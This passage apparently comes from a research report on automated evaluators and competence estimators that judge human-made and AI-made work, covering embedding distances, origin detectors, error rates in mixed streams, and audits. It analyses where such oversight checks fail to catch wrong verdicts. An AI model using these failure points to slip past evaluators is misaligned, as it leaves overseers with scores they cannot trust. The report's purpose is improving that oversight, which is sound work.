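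A reward model of this kind could misjudge human work in at least two ways. It may never have learned to recognise qualities that AI responses lack, such as an unusual but effective structure. It may also have learned to penalise features that mark a poor AI response but are harmless in a person's writing, such as an abrupt opening or a spelling mistake. In the story experiment, the judge gave human stories lower and more varied scores than AI stories, which is compatible with both conjectures, but the judge was a general language model, not a reward model.

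People can easily overlook low scores for good human work when an oversight system is designed to catch bad work. These scores still do harm if the system ranks applicants, or if developers use them to choose which human texts to train on.

### How far apart the texts lie

Several competence estimators depend on the distance between a new input and known examples, so it matters how human-written and AI-written texts are arranged. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Human Texts Are Outliers*, turned texts into embeddings with the language model RoBERTa and measured the average cosine distance between them, which is 0 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 2 for those that point in opposite directions. They used one collection of ordinary texts and one that included texts altered to mislead detectors.

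| Average distance | Ordinary texts | Collection with altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Between two AI texts | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Between two human texts | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Between an AI text and a human text | 1.60 | 0.79 |

In both collections, the AI texts clustered more tightly than the human texts. Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different embedding. Essays by the same model on the same topic were generally closer in meaning than human essays on that topic, though the 2023 Llama model's essays were about as varied as the human ones.

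Neither study tested a competence estimator, so the following is an inference from these averages. Suppose an estimator is calibrated only on human texts and rejects any input that lies unusually far from them. With distances like those in the first column, it would reject nearly every AI text, including those that the evaluator judges correctly. With distances like those in the second column, an AI text would be closer to the human examples than they are to each other, so the estimator would accept it even if the evaluator's verdict were wrong.

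If the calibration set contained only AI texts, a new AI text would have very close neighbours and look familiar whether or not the evaluator could judge it, while a new human text would look unfamiliar even if it was ordinary by human standards.

How far this applies to a real system depends on the embedding. Zeng and colleagues used one trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls some texts together and pushes others apart. It placed human and AI texts on nearly opposite sides, at a distance of 1.60. An embedding that mainly represents topic might place a human essay and an AI essay on the same question close together.

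### A stream that mixes both kinds of work

Suppose an evaluator's accepted verdicts are wrong on 5% of human-made items and 25% of AI-made items, and 60% of the items it judges are AI-made. If the system accepts verdicts on both kinds at the same rate, the selective error rate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 25% = 17%, whereas an overseer who calibrated on human-made work alone would expect 5%.

The result also depends on how often the system accepts each kind.

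| Human-made items accepted | AI-made items accepted | AI-made share of accepted items | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 43% | 13.6% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 17% |
| 40% | 80% | 75% | 20% |

The rows range from a competence estimator that accepts verdicts on AI-made work less often than on human-made work to one that accepts them more often because it rates AI-made work as familiar. Even in the first row, the error rate is almost three times what the overseer expects. When the estimator accepts verdicts on both kinds of work equally often, the error rate passes 10% once AI-made items exceed a quarter of the stream.

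### Detecting the origin and switching evaluator

One remedy is to detect whether a person or a language model made the work, then send it to an evaluator suited to that kind. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) reports results for five small language models fine-tuned as detectors. All five reached an AUROC of at least 0.994 on texts from the collection they had trained on, but did worse on texts from another source.

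In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this failure more closely. They trained a RoBERTa detector on nine of ten kinds of text, such as news summaries, restaurant reviews and scientific writing, and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had left out each kind once. The test sets contained 5,000 human and 5,000 AI texts in total. The detector gave 60.4% of the human texts at least a 0.95 probability of being AI-written.

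The detector's confidence did not help identify these mistakes. It assigned at least 95% probability to its answer on 99.4% of all the texts, but only 69% of those answers were right. Nearly all the errors were human texts labelled as AI. The detector still ranked texts well, with an average AUROC of 0.93, because the AI texts usually got probabilities even closer to 1. But a cut-off chosen on familiar text would have failed.

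To see how this affects switching, suppose the system accepts every verdict and a second evaluator has the first one's two error rates from the mixture example, but swapped. The second evaluator is wrong on 5% of AI-made items and 25% of human-made ones.

| Policy | Error on human-made items | Error on AI-made items | Error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator for everything | 5% | 25% | 17% |
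| Second evaluator for everything | 25% | 5% | 13% |
| Switching with a perfect detector | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Switching with a detector that mislabels 60% of human items | 17% | 5% | 10% |

Switching still gives a lower overall error rate than either evaluator alone. Most of the remaining errors are on human-made work, which the first evaluator would have judged correctly 95% of the time. Without a second evaluator, a system that escalates whatever looks AI-made escalates all of the AI-made work and 60% of the human-made work, or 84% of the stream.

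Shen and colleagues adapted the detector using ten human and ten AI labeled examples of the new kind of text, then combined the adapted version with the original. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, the share of AI texts detected rose from 59% to 69%.

Detectors also go out of date as AI models and human writing change. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) reports that after the release of GPT-5.4, the commercial detector Pangram identified only 34% of the new model's texts as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. In the same paper, an existing method trained on scientific abstracts from 2010 attributed 15.1% of the sentences in abstracts from 2020 to AI, when the true share was close to zero. Retraining on recent human writing is difficult because it is hard to verify that a person wrote it without AI.

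Many texts have no single origin, since people edit AI drafts and use AI to edit their own. Shen and colleagues trained a detector with a third category for these mixed texts, and its accuracy fell from 94% on familiar subjects to 73% on unfamiliar ones. Even knowing a text's origin would solve only part of the problem. In the essay experiment, an overseer who knew that an AI had written the essay still would not have known whether e-rater's score was likely to be 0.3 or 2.2 points too high.

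### What the shift does to each competence estimator

Zhong and colleagues' experiment comes closest to calibrating on human work and testing on AI work, but only the engine's scores had been calibrated, not an estimate of its competence or a threshold for accepting those scores. None of these studies tests the opposite case, in which a reward model trained on AI responses scores human ones. The effects on most estimators therefore have to be inferred from indirect evidence.

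#### Local accuracy

If similarity depends on language, the nearest neighbours of a polished AI essay in a calibration set of human work are polished human essays. E-rater probably scored those correctly, because polished human essays usually have substance too. The estimate of e-rater's competence would then be high for the AI essays it overrates.

Adding AI-made work to the calibration set should help, since the neighbours of an AI essay would then often be other AI essays. But essays from one model can be so alike that seven neighbours provide little more evidence than one or two. A new model's essays would also have neighbours from older models, and e-rater's errors varied widely between models.

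#### Distance

Zhong and colleagues' data allow a rough test of whether an engine misjudges unfamiliar work more than familiar work. On five of the seven e-rater features they report, the average for the 2023 Llama model's essays was closer to the human average than GPT-4o's was. Of all the models, Llama was also the one whose essays a detector using these features was least accurate at telling from human ones, at 94.8%, compared with 98.8% for GPT-4o. Yet e-rater overrated Llama's essays by 2.22 points and GPT-4o's by only 0.65.

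By this measure, e-rater made its largest errors on the essays that looked most human. The comparison uses averages for a few models, and measuring the distance for each essay might work better. Still, the comparison shows that rejecting work in proportion to its distance from human writing could remove the essays e-rater misjudged less and keep those it misjudged most.

#### The evaluator's own confidence

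AI text is more predictable to a language model than human text. The usual measure is perplexity,

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tᵢ | earlier tokens) ),

where tᵢ is the i-th of N tokens. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Baidya and colleagues found that AI texts had systematically lower perplexity than human texts, so much so that this measure alone separated the two with an AUROC of about 0.91.

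A judge may be more confident in its verdicts on predictable text. In the story experiment, the judge tended to give stories with lower perplexity higher scores on all 11 dimensions. If its confidence also rises as perplexity falls, a confidence threshold will accept more AI-made work than human work, as in the last row of the acceptance table. None of these studies compared a judge's confidence with its errors separately for human-made and AI-made work.

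Agreement across repeated runs would have given no warning that the judge's scores for the AI stories differed from the human ratings. Tutone and colleagues ran the judge three times on each story, and on six of the 11 dimensions, including originality and overall creativity, it gave every AI story a 5. An estimator that treats agreement as confidence would have rated all of these verdicts as certain, though the human raters' averages were between 3 and 4.

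#### Disagreement between evaluators

In the translation experiment, all three evaluators rated the AI version higher on average, so comparing their averages would have given little warning. They may share a preference for smooth and literal translation, which the human translators sometimes gave up for effect. By contrast, the two types of scorer in Bevilacqua and colleagues' study disagreed about the GPT essays, so an overseer running both types would have seen that something was wrong.

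A useful pool would therefore combine evaluators that work in different ways, such as a feature-based engine and a language-model judge. Disagreement between them would only be a warning, since it does not show which evaluator to believe. The pool would also miss any error that both types make. E-rater and some of the scorers that marked GPT essays down rely on hand-designed features, yet e-rater marked AI essays up.

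#### Calibrated thresholds

A threshold calibrated on human work loses its guarantee on AI work because the two are not exchangeable. The effect can be as large as in the mixture example, where a true 5% became 17% even though neither the threshold nor the evaluator changed.

Weighting human-made calibration examples to match AI-made work is unlikely to give a reliable estimate of the evaluator's competence on AI-made work. The method requires the two kinds of work to overlap, and detectors can separate them almost perfectly on familiar material. The few human examples that resemble AI text would get very large weights, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on them.

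Jung and colleagues' threshold remained valid when different language models produced the responses, but switching from human to AI authors is probably a larger change. Zhong and colleagues' results on essays suggest that even switching between AI authors can sometimes cause problems.

#### A labelled sample of the new work

Trusted labels on a random sample of the current stream avoid these difficulties because they require no detector or similarity measure. The audit rule described earlier raises an alarm at 16 errors in 200 accepted verdicts, so an overseer who expected a 5% error rate would almost certainly notice a 17% rate.

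The same audit is much less sensitive while AI-made work is still rare. If AI-made work makes up 10% of accepted items and a quarter of the verdicts on it are wrong, the overall error rate is 7%, and the alarm goes off only about a third of the time. When authors declare their use of AI, or the overseer generates the work and so knows its origin, sampling human-made and AI-made work separately is better.

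An overseer can also use labels to correct scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) recommends estimating a language model's systematic error from a small set of human-scored essays and adjusting for it separately for each trait, because the error differs between traits. For AI-made essays, the correction would also have to differ between the models that wrote them. Subtracting GPT-4o's gap of 0.65 from the score of every AI essay in Zhong and colleagues' data would leave Gemini's scores about a third of a point too low and the 2023 Llama model's about 1.6 points too high. An overseer would need a new human-scored sample after each major model release.

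The labels are reliable only to the extent that raters don't know whether a human or an AI made the work. If raters suspect AI authorship and mark the work down for it, the evaluator will appear to overrate AI-made work even where its verdicts are fair. The overseer can check for this by asking raters, after they score each text, whether they think an AI wrote it. If they give lower scores to texts they suspect are AI-written, whether or not an AI wrote them, part of the evaluator's apparent error comes from the raters.
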